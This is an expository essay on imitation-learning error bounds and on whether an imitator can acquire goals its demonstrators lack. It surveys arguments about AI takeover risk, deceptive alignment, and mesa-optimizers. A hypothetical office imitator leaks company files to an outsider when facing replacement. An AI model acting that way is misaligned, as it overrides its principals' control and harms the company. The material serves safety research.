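# Imitation learning error bounds and whether an imitator can acquire goals its demonstrators lack

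## What imitation learning is and what would count as a new goal

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to act by copying someone else's actions. Designers collect examples of what a person did in various situations and adjust the system until it tends to do the same. The method's main attraction is that they do not have to define success. Showing a robot how to grasp an object, for example, is usually easier than writing a formula that scores grasps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) mentions self-driving cars, helicopter flight and game-playing programs among the uses of imitation learning. Training a language model to predict the next word of a text also fits the framework.

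Theorists have proved upper limits, called error bounds, on how much an imitation learner's behaviour can differ from the behaviour it copies. Some people think these bounds imply that a good enough imitator will pursue only the aims of the people it copies. Others think they imply only that any different aims will rarely show in its behaviour.

Suppose a company records an office worker's emails and bookings for two years, including which meetings she accepted, which hotels she chose and what she wrote to clients. It trains a system on this record, then lets it run her mailbox and calendar, with someone checking only after every 1,000 decisions. She never gave an outside account access to the company's files in those two years. Could the system do so at a moment when it mattered, because the access would bring about an outcome she never worked towards?

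Companies have begun to gather records of this kind. In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that new software would capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps to help train agents that do office tasks on their own (iTnews, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*). Meta's technology chief did not spell out how the company would train them, so it is unclear how much of the training is imitation. In June, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta would pause the programme for an unknown time.

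### Demonstrators, imitators and policies

The office worker is the demonstrator, meaning the person or program whose actions the learner copies. Machine-learning papers often say "expert", though the theory does not require her to be good at her job. The trained system is the imitator. Both follow a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action after each history of things seen and done. Policies use probabilities because a person may act differently in the same situation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients by intuition. Many clients want variety from night to night. The agent could not write down the probabilities she uses, but a good imitator has to match them.

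An episode is one run of decisions from a fresh start to a stop. The horizon, written T, is the number of decisions in an episode, so T = 1,000 for the office system. Most of the theory assumes that every episode restarts from the same kind of conditions, as a video game does, but office work doesn't restart this way. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client after a bad message, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients will need. Cohen and colleagues' theorems don't assume restarts, so they are easier to apply to the office.

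Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to train an imitator. The learner gets recorded demonstrations and has no further access to the demonstrator. In the version that Foster and colleagues study, the training procedure computes a penalty of ln(1/p) for each recorded action, where p is the probability that the current model gives to the action the demonstrator took. It then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the action a 90% chance and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Language models learn to predict words using the same penalty.

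In online imitation learning, the learner can also get actions from the demonstrator while it is acting. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced a version called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". DAgger first trains an imitator on the worker's own record. The imitator then runs the mailbox, the worker marks what she would have done in each situation that comes up, and her answers are added to the data used to train the next imitator. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations that imitators get into, which may be quite unlike the ones she gets into herself.

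### Why acting differs from predicting

An imitator's outputs change its later inputs, as Ross and colleagues point out. This breaks standard learning theory's assumption that the examples a system meets in use come independently from the same source as its training examples. A spam filter comes close to meeting that assumption, because its verdict on one message has next to no effect on which message arrives next. But suppose the office system accepts two meetings for the same hour, and the next morning the mailbox holds an annoyed message from a client. The worker never double-booked anyone, so the record has no example of how she would reply, and another mistake becomes more likely. Researchers call the resulting growth in total error compounding error. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that robots face the same problem in a harsher form, since a failed action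 may damage an object or leave the robot where its original plan cannot continue.

A subtler difference is in what the imitator infers from its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model trained to predict sequences can, when people use it to act, treat its own actions as evidence about the task. Suppose the worker learned clients' hotel preferences in unrecorded phone calls. In her emails, a booking at the Bristol is then good evidence that the client asked for it. The imitator, which had no such call, picks the Bristol more or less at random and then makes predictions as though the client had asked for it. It writes "as you requested" and books the Bristol again next month. Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions and trace them to hidden factors that influenced the demonstrator's choices. Without hidden factors, the problem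 does not arise. Their remedy is to train the model to treat its own actions as interventions, from which it can learn only through their effects.

The system has no preference for the Bristol over any other hotel, although someone could easily mistake its repeated bookings for one. A definition of "new goal" must exclude such cases.

### Weights and distances

In much of the theory, the learner is Bayesian. It starts with a list of candidate policies and gives each a probability, called the prior weight, before seeing any data. After seeing the demonstrator's actions, it multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the candidate gave to those actions, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior weights.

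Suppose a worker can accept or decline an invitation, and there are two candidate policies for her. Candidate A accepts 90% of the time and candidate B 50%, and each has a prior weight of one half. If she accepts one invitation, A's posterior weight rises to 64%. If she accepts ten in a row, it rises to 99.7%. If she declines the first invitation, it falls to 17%. Candidates that give identical probabilities to everything in the record keep their original ratio of weights however long the record grows, so the prior decides between them. One common prior, which Cohen and colleagues use as an example, treats candidates as computer programs and halves the prior weight for each extra bit of program length.

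Realizability is the assumption that the demonstrator's true policy is among those the learner can represent. For a Bayesian learner, the true policy must be on the list with a prior weight above zero. If the worker accepts each invitation with 70% probability and the list holds only A and B, realizability fails. A longer record then makes the learner increasingly certain of B, even though B is wrong. The assumption is hard to check for a real person. Cohen and colleagues weaken it by allowing any countable list, such as every policy that a computer program can compute. Foster and colleagues assume it for most of their results but extend the main ones to cases where it fails.

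To state how good a copy is, theorists need a distance between the demonstrator's probabilities and the imitator's. The KL divergence from P to Q is the sum, over all actions a, of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)). It measures, in units called nats, how badly Q stands in for P when P is the truth. It is asymmetric, so the order matters. The squared Hellinger distance is the sum over actions of (√P(a) − √Q(a))², which comes out the same in either order and never exceeds 2. (Some authors halve it.) With two actions, both are easy to work out:

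| Worker accepts | Imitator accepts | KL, worker to imitator | KL, imitator to worker | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.211 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.010 | infinite | 0.010 |

The bottom row matters more for the question of goals. There, the worker never declines and the imitator declines one time in a hundred. The KL divergence from worker to imitator is tiny, but from imitator to worker it is infinite, because the imitator does something to which the worker's policy assigns zero probability. A bound on the KL divergence is therefore of little use to a reader who doesn't know its direction. Foster and colleagues prefer the Hellinger distance because the penalty ln(1/p) has no upper limit, and the Hellinger distance still allows guarantees that don't depend on how large that penalty gets.

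They also apply the distance to whole episodes rather than single decisions, which can make it much larger. Suppose the office system faces 1,000 invitations in a row and declines each with an independent chance of 1%. Per decision, its squared Hellinger distance from a worker who always accepts is 0.010. Over the episode, the distance is about 1.99, close to the maximum of 2, because the system will almost certainly decline at least one invitation.

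### Three things "having a goal" can mean

When people say that a system has a goal, they may be describing its behaviour or its internal workings, and much of the disagreement over imitators comes from switching between these two meanings.

In the behavioural sense, a system has a goal if its actions tend to bring about some outcome and it adjusts when circumstances change so that the same outcome still comes about. Without the requirement to adjust, anything would have a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) note in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that even a brick or a bottle cap arguably has a "behavioural objective", if only the objective of behaving exactly as it does. The office system's preference for the Bristol would also not count as a goal in this sense if it disappeared once an email stated what the client wanted.

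A system may also represent someone's goal without having that goal itself. For example, a system can probably predict whom the worker will email next more accurately if it represents her goal of keeping a particular client. A historian's notes on Napoleon represent his goals in the same way.

The remaining meaning is that the system contains a learned planner and acts on the planner's output. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They call a trained model that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, which is much the same thing as a learned planner. The objective used in its search is its mesa-objective. Training selects models for their outputs and never sets the mesa-objective directly, so it may differ from the objective the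 designers trained for. Whether a system counts as an optimizer under this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does no searching itself, although the person who designed it did.

A system can also plan without acting on the plan. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk. One reply imagines a planning subroutine inside an imitator that works out which keystrokes would get computers manufactured, using emails and a bank account. No computers get made unless something sends the emails. If the imitator uses the plan only to predict what a human planner would type next, it contains planning without having the plan's goal. This seems right,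 but in the office example the imitator's predictions are the emails that get sent, so the reply depends on the plan being one the worker herself would have made.

For judging error bounds, it is useful to define a novel goal by behaviour, as an outcome that the imitator's behaviour steers towards although no demonstrator's behaviour would in the same circumstances. If the worker pads her expenses and the system learns to pad them too, the goal is bad but not novel. If the system opens the company's files to an outside account only in the weeks when someone plans to replace it, and tries another route when the first one fails, then it has a novel goal, regardless of its internal workings. Such an act is a chosen deviation, meaning a departure from imitation that happens only in circumstances where it serves the novel goal, whereas sending an email to the wrong Peter is a random mistake.

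The phrase "in the same circumstances" can make the definition hard to apply. The imitator's own actions may lead it into a situation the worker has never faced, and we can then only guess what she would have done.

The bounds concern only behaviour. Error rates, KL divergences and Hellinger distances are computed from action probabilities alone, so two programs with the same action probabilities get the same score, even if one is a vast table of stock replies and the other plans every message. Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things may behave identically until a maze has a blue door. Knowing that a system contains a planner doesn't settle how it will behave either, since Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether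 search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

### Four views

Cohen and Hutter hold that close imitation is enough to prevent a takeover. No human has ever taken total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be an extremely poor copy, and they expect advanced imitators to copy well. A second view is that predicting people who plan may require machinery that can plan, possibly including what Hubinger and colleagues call "internal motives", and that this machinery might end up serving an objective no demonstrator had. Others worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model with other goals imitates during training and deviates afterwards. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, see a danger in the demonstrators' own goals, since a system that learns to imitate what humans produce plausibly picks up human drives such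 as self-preservation.

Michael Cohen co-wrote both the paper with Hutter and the one with Bengio, and the two conflict less than they seem to. A drive copied faithfully from people is not a new goal, but Bengio and colleagues think it could still be dangerous in a system with superhuman capabilities.

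## The view that close imitation is enough

Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation fits into a few sentences. It has three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

An imitator that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore differ from a human in two ways and be easy to distinguish from one. Cohen and Hutter conclude that this outcome is very unlikely.

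They also think this simple case puts the burden of proof on those who predict catastrophe. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, which is a safe target, so the claim that such training ends in catastrophe should surprise us, and anyone who makes it should establish every step with great care. In their view, none of the six arguments they answer does this.

This is a fair demand to make of people who say that imitators would likely cause extinction. But a company deciding whether to switch on a powerful imitator might want the chance of disaster to be below one in a million, and it can't establish that by finding gaps in other people's arguments for disaster.

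Cohen and Hutter are optimistic about imitators, but they worry about reinforcement learning agents, which learn to choose whatever actions earn the most reward, and about similar systems that plan over the long term. Designers train these systems to be as competent as possible, whereas they train imitators to be as human-like as possible. Suppose the office system earned a reward for every contract signed. A cleverer version might work out that showing clients the company's files gets contracts signed faster, whereas a cleverer imitator would only get better at predicting what the worker would do. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict the spread of long-term planners, and they fear that applying the same rules to imitators would stall the effort.

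An exemption for imitators would cover few of the leading AI products. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive "base policy". The base policy imitates human text, but the finished model also pursues reward.

### Means or will

No human has taken total control, but this may be because nobody was able to. If so, we can learn little from history about what a faithful copy of a person would do if it were able to. The office example has the same problem on a small scale. The worker never gave an outside account access to the company's files. Perhaps she never would, or perhaps her login didn't allow it and she would have done it in her first week if it had. Her two-year record looks the same either way, so we can't use it to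 predict what a good copy of her would do with an administrator's login.

Imitators may well have abilities that their demonstrators lack. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives several reasons why imitation need not keep a system at human level. Developers train the system on almost all written text, so it can plan with broader knowledge than any one person has. It can carry out plans faster than people can, and millions of copies can exchange information far more quickly than people can talk. The paper also mentions specialized search algorithms like those in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Developers would have to add that kind of search, since it would not result from imitation, but they can run almost any program at high speed and in many copies.

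Cohen can't easily reply that imitators would be too weak to take over, because he has hoped for strong ones. In an earlier forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, he asked whether a very large number of imitators, running much faster than people, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. His plan was to put a group of cooperative people in a house with a computer, show them images and videos, record what they type, learn the group's policy and then freeze it. Imitators that could stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world would have something close to the means to take over, which no human has had.

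The argument then has to rest on what people want. A defender can say that few people want unlimited power. Someone with ten million dollars seldom risks it all for ten trillion, because extra money adds less and less to her life, and a good copy of her would seldom take that risk either. This is probably true of most people, but some do seek as much power as they can get, and a small minority could be enough to pose a danger. If one person in 10,000 would seize total control given the chance, a million faithful imitators of randomly chosen people would include about 100 that would try. A million copies of one carefully chosen person would probably be safer, but if that person would seize control, nearly all of the copies would try to as well.

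The premise about extinction partly addresses this worry. Most people who want to rule also want subjects, and nearly all of them want their families to live, so a faithful copy of a would-be dictator would probably keep humanity alive. That is enough for Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, which is about takeovers that end in extinction. But their argument offers little reassurance about a takeover that leaves everyone alive and powerless.

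The safety of close imitation also depends on whether people stay decent in conditions nobody has experienced. Wei Dai, replying to Cohen's post, shared another reader's concern that humans, and so their imitations, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. In the same discussion, Cohen argued that moderate errors in copying human values would not be catastrophic. In Cohen's view, treating a person as completely indifferent to human life would be an extreme error, and operators could keep control by offering ordinary incentives. An imitator would have to be very unlike a human to lead a rebellion against everyone's interests. This reply is reasonable for inaccurate copies, but it doesn't address an accurate copy of someone who would behave badly with great power.

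### Imitation as a slow upload

Cole Wyeth's 2025 proposal, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, makes a bolder claim for imitation. An AI is aligned with a person if it reliably acts on her values. Wyeth's simplest argument is that this requires the AI both to represent her values accurately and to care about them, and that making it care is surprisingly hard. A faithful imitator needs no separate step for this. If the office worker looks after a client because she values the relationship, a copy of her whole way of acting will look after the client too.

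The proposal starts from a thought experiment in which someone scans a person's brain and runs a digital copy of it at high speed. The copy would be more capable than the original, but Wyeth is confident that it would typically still care about the person at least a little. So a more intelligent agent can be aligned with a less intelligent one, and he suspects there may be no other way to achieve this. An imitator could approach the same result without a scanner, by learning about the person bit by bit from her behaviour. He allows that some treatment would make the copy stop caring about her, such as running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane.

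Wyeth is less optimistic than Cohen and Hutter about what happens by default. He suspects that imitation learning with massive neural networks is unsafe until someone solves several problems, most of which concern faithfulness. The imitator has to keep acting as the person would, for a long time and in circumstances the training data don't cover. Even a perfect copy would tend to diverge from the person as the two had different experiences, so it would have to keep studying her to know what she wanted.

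He suggests giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity, which would make her actions much easier to predict. The learner might then just detect choices she had already made, so the designers would supply older and older recordings as training went on. They would also train the learner from scratch instead of adapting a huge existing model, so that a failed attempt would probably not begin much smarter than a human. He says the biggest obstacle is constructing the training environment carefully enough that the learner has to predict only the person, not the outside world.

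A commenter in *A world of competing human emulations* wrote that big differences in power have always been "a recipe for abuse", and that uploading would allow bigger ones than ever before. Wyeth found this unconvincing, because people would put a massive effort into planning if uploading began to look practical. That may be so, but safety would then depend on a plan for restraining powerful copies as well as on close imitation.

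### Copying how a person learns

Steven Byrnes objected that people keep learning for years, while ordinary imitation training ends and leaves a fixed network. If the office worker masters a new accounting system next spring, a frozen copy of her might not be able to. Designers could add another mechanism for continued learning, but then the system would no longer be a pure imitator, and arguments that pure imitators are safe would no longer apply to it. Byrnes gave the example of a Pac-Man program that learns from players who are nice to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning from the game's score, it will soon stop being nice.

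Wyeth replied that he wanted to train by imitation alone, using better algorithms that would also copy how the person learns. Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Someone would stop AlphaZero's training at grandmaster level, an Elo rating of 2500, and train another network on the full record of its improvement. Byrnes asked whether that network could then keep improving to 3500, far beyond any human, with no further changes to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Both men thought it could not, but Wyeth expected that a future imitation learner could, given a chess simulator and about as many practice games as AlphaZero would play.

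In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), Byrnes imagines training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read while it works. He predicts that the model could not then solve tricky problems the books don't cover. Weeks of study change a human student's brain, so she comes to understand a sentence about eigenvectors that meant nothing to her at first. But the model's weights stay fixed, so each time it produces a word it has to make sense of the books again in a limited number of processing steps.

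Commenters objected that the model could write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes answered that the notes would only be more text that the model lacked the concepts to understand. One commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes it could use. That may work, but the system would no longer be a pure imitator, and Byrnes's complaint was about pure imitation. He acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

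Part of this disagreement disappears because a policy specifies what to do after every possible history, including one with a year of practice on the new accounting system. In that sense, a perfect imitator copies her learning automatically. Byrnes is in effect denying realizability, because he thinks no network with fixed weights can represent a person who keeps learning. Wyeth would enlarge what the learner can represent, for example by letting it simulate changes to its own weights while it acts. Byrnes accepted that imitation could in principle work this way. If designers wrote down a family of learning algorithms that included the person's own, imitation could find the one that matched her.

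He then asked why Wyeth needed anything more complicated than a million copies of such an imitator, running at 100 times human speed. One of Wyeth's reasons was that it may be hard to imitate a human faithfully for 1,000 years, which would take only ten years at that speed. No human has lived for 1,000 years, so it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be. This is a serious difficulty for the whole view, because an error rate is measured by comparing the imitator with a demonstrator.

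### What imitation costs

Even if faithful imitators are safe, people may decline to build them. Adam Shimi argued that the imitation algorithm of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda faces this problem, because an imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, and developers will have a massive incentive to abandon imitation if any other method produces superhuman systems. Hubinger and others, in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), likewise see no reason to believe that pure imitation would generalize beyond the ability of the humans it copies. Cohen and Hutter themselves argue informally, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), that a cautious planning agent would significantly outperform some of the people it learns from, and so outperform imitators too.

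Critics can complain without contradiction that imitators would be too powerful and also that they would be too weak to compete. A thousand copies of the office worker could get through far more work than any human while still making her mistakes. They might have unprecedented power and still lose to a reinforcement learner at any task with a clear score.

Safe imitators may also arrive too late. Wei Dai argued that an imitator has to copy people in full detail, quirks included, because we don't know which details are safe to leave out. A reinforcement learner can model people as coarsely as its task allows. Cohen agreed that this gives reinforcement learning a large advantage in chess and some in driving. But he thought a system capable of taking over the world would have to model human strategic reasoning, which is also the hard part of imitating people.

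Wyeth accepts that pure imitation carries "a significant alignment tax", meaning a disadvantage accepted for the sake of safety, and he guesses that this disadvantage would increase as systems grow. He hopes that fast imitators could speed up safety research while society pauses more dangerous methods. So far, developers have behaved much as Shimi feared. They had strong imitators of human text and used reinforcement learning to turn them into something other than pure imitators.

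### What the view needs from mathematics

Cohen and Hutter's paper contains no proof that advanced imitators will imitate well. To support their view, a theorem would have to show that the imitator's chance of causing any given event is at most the demonstrator's chance in the same position, plus a small error. Given such a theorem, if the worker would never open the files to an outsider, the imitator's chance of doing so would be no larger than the error.

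The bound has to cover whole trajectories, from the start of a run to its end, because one mistake can lead to completely different events, as Cohen and colleagues warn. It also has to hold in deployment, not just on the demonstrator's recorded decisions, because a deployed imitator meets situations that its own actions have created and may have powers that the demonstrator never had.

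## Error bounds for imitators trained on recorded demonstrations

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on an imitator's behaviour over a whole episode. It shows that a system trained only on recorded demonstrations can perform worse than its demonstrator by an amount that grows with the square of the episode's length.

Suppose each step of a T-step episode has a cost between 0 and 1. In the office system, a step might cost 1 if any client is angry and 0 otherwise. Let e be the imitator's error rate, the chance that its action differs from the worker's, averaged over the situations the worker gets into. The imitator's expected total cost is then at most the worker's plus T²e. This holds however the costs are assigned within that range, so the designers don't need to know which costs matter.

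The proof is short if the worker always does the same thing in the same situation. Until its first mistake, the imitator is in the same situations she would be in, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most its error rate on her situations at step t. Adding these chances over all T steps gives at most Te for the chance of any mistake in the episode. After a mistake, the imitator may be somewhere she never went, and e doesn't measure how it behaves there. At worst, the cost of every remaining step is 1 higher than it would have been. At most T steps remain, so the expected extra cost is at most T × Te.

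Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the losses for an imitator that errs with the same chance e at every step and never gets back on track. Its first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1−e)^(t−1) and costs it the remaining T−t+1 steps. For T = 1,000 and e = 0.00001, the sum is about 5 steps. If the imitator could recover from every mistake at once, each would cost one step and the expected loss would be only 0.01. The table keeps e at 0.00001 and lengthens the episode:

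| Decisions per episode | Chance of any mistake | Steps lost, no recovery | Steps lost, instant recovery | T²e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 5.0 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 2.0% | 19.9 | 0.02 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 484 | 0.10 | 1,000 |

When the imitator cannot recover from a mistake, doubling the length of a short episode roughly quadruples the average loss, because there are twice as many chances to make a mistake and twice as many steps to lose after one. These averages cover episodes with very different losses. In the top row, 99 episodes in 100 contain no mistake, and the other one loses about 500 steps.

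Whether a mistake is recoverable depends on both the task and the imitator. Ross and colleagues prove a bound of uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If she can always repair the damage within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But e is the error rate in the situations the imitator reaches, which recorded demonstrations may not cover. The office worker could probably smooth over a double booking with a short apology, but the system has no example of such an apology to copy unless a method such as DAgger supplies it.

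### Tasks on which every learner does badly

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which an imitator with error rate e loses about T²e. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that this does not prove a limit on all learners, since behavioural cloning makes no mistakes on that example after one demonstration. The example shows how much an imitator can lose at a given error rate, but a sensible learner would not have that error rate.

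Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any learner, there is a task on which its expected loss is at least of the order of |S|T²/n, even if the learner can question the demonstrator while acting. Here |S| is the number of different situations, T is the number of steps in an episode, and n is the number of recorded episodes. Behavioural cloning achieves the same order of loss when the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation, so in the worst case no method beats it by more than a constant factor.

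Their hard tasks contain situations that never came up in training, where the learner has to guess because it knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor what its own actions would lead to. For example, suppose an office episode has 100 decisions and the record holds 1,000 episodes. At each step, any of ten rare requests may arrive, each with a chance of about 1 in 1,000, and each request has two possible replies. The right reply may differ from step to step, so a recorded reply to a request at step 5 doesn't show how to answer the same request at step 6. A wrong reply ruins the rest of the episode.

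A given request at a given step has about a 37% chance of never appearing in the record. The imitator guesses in those cases and is wrong half the time, for an error rate of about 0.0018 per step. On average, it loses about nine of the 100 steps. A longer record would help with this task, but for any amount of data, there is a similar task with rarer and more numerous requests that is still hard. Knowing how the environment responds to actions helps more. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for that case whose loss grows as T^1.5 instead of T^2.

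In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) find the same quadratic growth, now in the effective horizon, for tasks that have no fixed end and give later steps less weight. Their hard environment has only three states: a starting state and two that the agent can never leave.

A version with 1,000 steps shows why such a simple task is enough. If the imitator makes mistakes only on the first decision, an average error rate of 0.00001 over 1,000 decisions allows a 1% chance of error on that decision. If that error leads to a loss of 1 at each of the 1,000 steps, the expected loss is 10, which equals T²e and is twice the expected loss when mistakes are spread evenly.

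Xu and colleagues also study adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the imitator learns to make the two harder to tell apart. If training works as intended, the performance gap between imitator and demonstrator then grows only in proportion to the effective horizon. However, the imitator has to practise in the environment, so it no longer learns from recordings alone. Xu and colleagues caution that their result does not mean adversarial imitation is better overall.

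### Counting episodes instead of decisions

Foster and colleagues showed that behavioural cloning often does much better than the quadratic bound suggests. The older argument bounds the error rate per decision, then converts it into a loss per episode. Each step can be tight on its own, but combining them can make the final bound too large by a factor of T. Foster and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole episodes directly.

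A bound is easy to derive when the office worker always takes the same action in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a finite list Π of |Π| policies that do likewise, one of which is hers. Training selects a policy that matches every recorded action. If a policy departs from hers at some point in a fraction p of episodes, the chance that it matches her in all n independent recorded episodes is (1−p)^n. When p is greater than ln(|Π|/δ)/n, that chance is below δ/|Π|. At most |Π| policies have so large a p, so the chance that any of them matches every recorded action is below δ.

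Setting δ = 0.01, for example, we can be 99% confident that the chosen imitator departs from the worker in at most a fraction ln(100|Π|)/n of episodes. This bound doesn't depend on the number of decisions per episode, because we consider only whether an episode contains a departure. A longer episode also gives us more chances to detect a bad candidate.

The general theorem allows policies that use probabilities. It says that behavioural cloning with the penalty ln(1/p) produces an imitator that satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

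squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The distance is between two probability distributions over whole trajectories, one produced by the demonstrator and the other by the imitator in the same environment. As before, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of independent recorded episodes. The failure probability δ allows for the chance that the recorded episodes misrepresent the demonstrator's behavior. The theorem also assumes realizability.

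The choice of penalty matters because penalties add up over an episode while probabilities multiply, so the total penalty is ln(1/q), where q is the probability that a candidate gives to all of the demonstrator's actions in that episode. The environment's contribution to the probability of the trajectory is the same for every candidate, so minimizing the penalty selects the candidate that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood, and statisticians have long known how quickly it approaches the true distribution. Each trajectory counts as one observation, however many decisions it contains.

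If the demonstrator is deterministic, the imitator's expected extra cost is at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance, where R is the largest possible total cost of an episode. This step adds no factor of T because the demonstrator and imitator follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same whether the demonstrator acts and the imitator predicts her actions, or the imitator acts and we ask what she would have done.

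The bound can still depend on the horizon T in two ways. If every step can cost up to 1, then R = T and the bound on the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If the imitator may also use a separate, unrelated rule at every step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to T too, making the bound quadratic again. This happens in the office example with the rare requests, where the right reply differs from step to step. For classes that use the same weights at every step, as most neural networks do, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better than linear growth, even one that can question the demonstrator.

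Their experiments fit the theory. They trained demonstrators by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, then trained imitators on episodes of various lengths. The imitators' shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with episode length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. Results for generated text were similar but less clear.

The bound is less useful for numerical estimates. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to single out one policy from the list, which is very few for a neural network. Then ln|Π| is 693, and with δ = 0.01 and 100,000 recorded episodes the bound is 0.014. But a worker who makes 100 decisions a day produces about 50,000 in two years, or 50 episodes of 1,000. The bound is then about 28, which is useless because the squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2. Versions for infinite classes replace ln|Π| with a measure of the class's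 flexibility. For a simple class with d adjustable weights, the distance is at most on the order of d/n, so a network with billions of weights would need an enormous number of episodes before a bound of this form guaranteed anything.

### Demonstrators who vary

Real people vary in their choices, which makes them harder to learn from. A single decline is enough to rule out a candidate that never declines invitations. But if the worker accepts 70% of invitations, you can't distinguish her from someone who accepts 71% by a single decision. That would take roughly 8,000 invitations to do with reasonable confidence.

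The bound on the Hellinger distance still holds for a demonstrator who makes random choices, but it converts into a weaker bound on cost. The extra cost now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The size of this effect depends on σ², which measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the total cost. If she picks at random between two equally good hotels, σ² is zero and the 1/n rate returns. If each of her choices can decide whether the whole episode succeeds, σ² can be as large as R². With costs of up to 1 per step, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy then grows with T², and Foster and colleagues show that no learner can avoid this.

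*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares the known results. Cutting the expected shortfall tenfold takes about ten times as many recorded episodes if the demonstrator never varies, and about 100 times as many if the demonstrator does. The upper and lower bounds agree on these rates, so a better analysis won't improve them. The paper finds the same hundredfold increase when the learner can also practise in the environment but never sees the rewards.

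### Actions on a continuous scale

The theory so far concerns actions from a list, such as words or button presses, but a robot arm's forces vary continuously. Suppose a demonstrator turns a wheel by exactly 30 degrees and the imitator turns it by 30.001. The copy is excellent, but because the actions differ, the error rate is 100% and the squared Hellinger distance is at its maximum of 2. A useful bound for continuous actions must account for how far apart the actions are.

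With that change, the worst case becomes much worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some tasks, any smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in use that is exponentially larger, as the horizon grows, than the error achievable on the demonstrator's own data. This holds even for tasks that look easy, where the demonstrator is deterministic and smooth, so that slightly different situations lead to slightly different actions, and the environment is stable, so that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast. Exponential growth soon overtakes any power of T. For example, a deviation of 0.001 degrees that grows by 5% a step reaches about 17 degrees after 200 steps.

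The proof uses two environments, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps her own environment steady but would destabilize the other. The record is too short for the learner to tell which environment it is in. Doing nothing would be safe, because both environments are stable when left alone, but it would imitate both demonstrators poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the recorded situations destabilizes one of the environments, where small errors then grow into large ones.

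Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a task built this way. Ordinary behavioural cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by a random process that can represent several distinct options, did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time, a practice called action chunking. Random actions and no action at all both caused larger errors than the trained imitators at first, but these errors did not build up, so both eventually beat every imitator.

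The negative result doesn't cover imitators that are not smooth, that use the history as well as the current situation, or whose randomness depends on the situation. Simple cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations and the demonstrator keeps the system steady. But if the environment itself may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. The worst case need not be typical, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions but showed no such growth.

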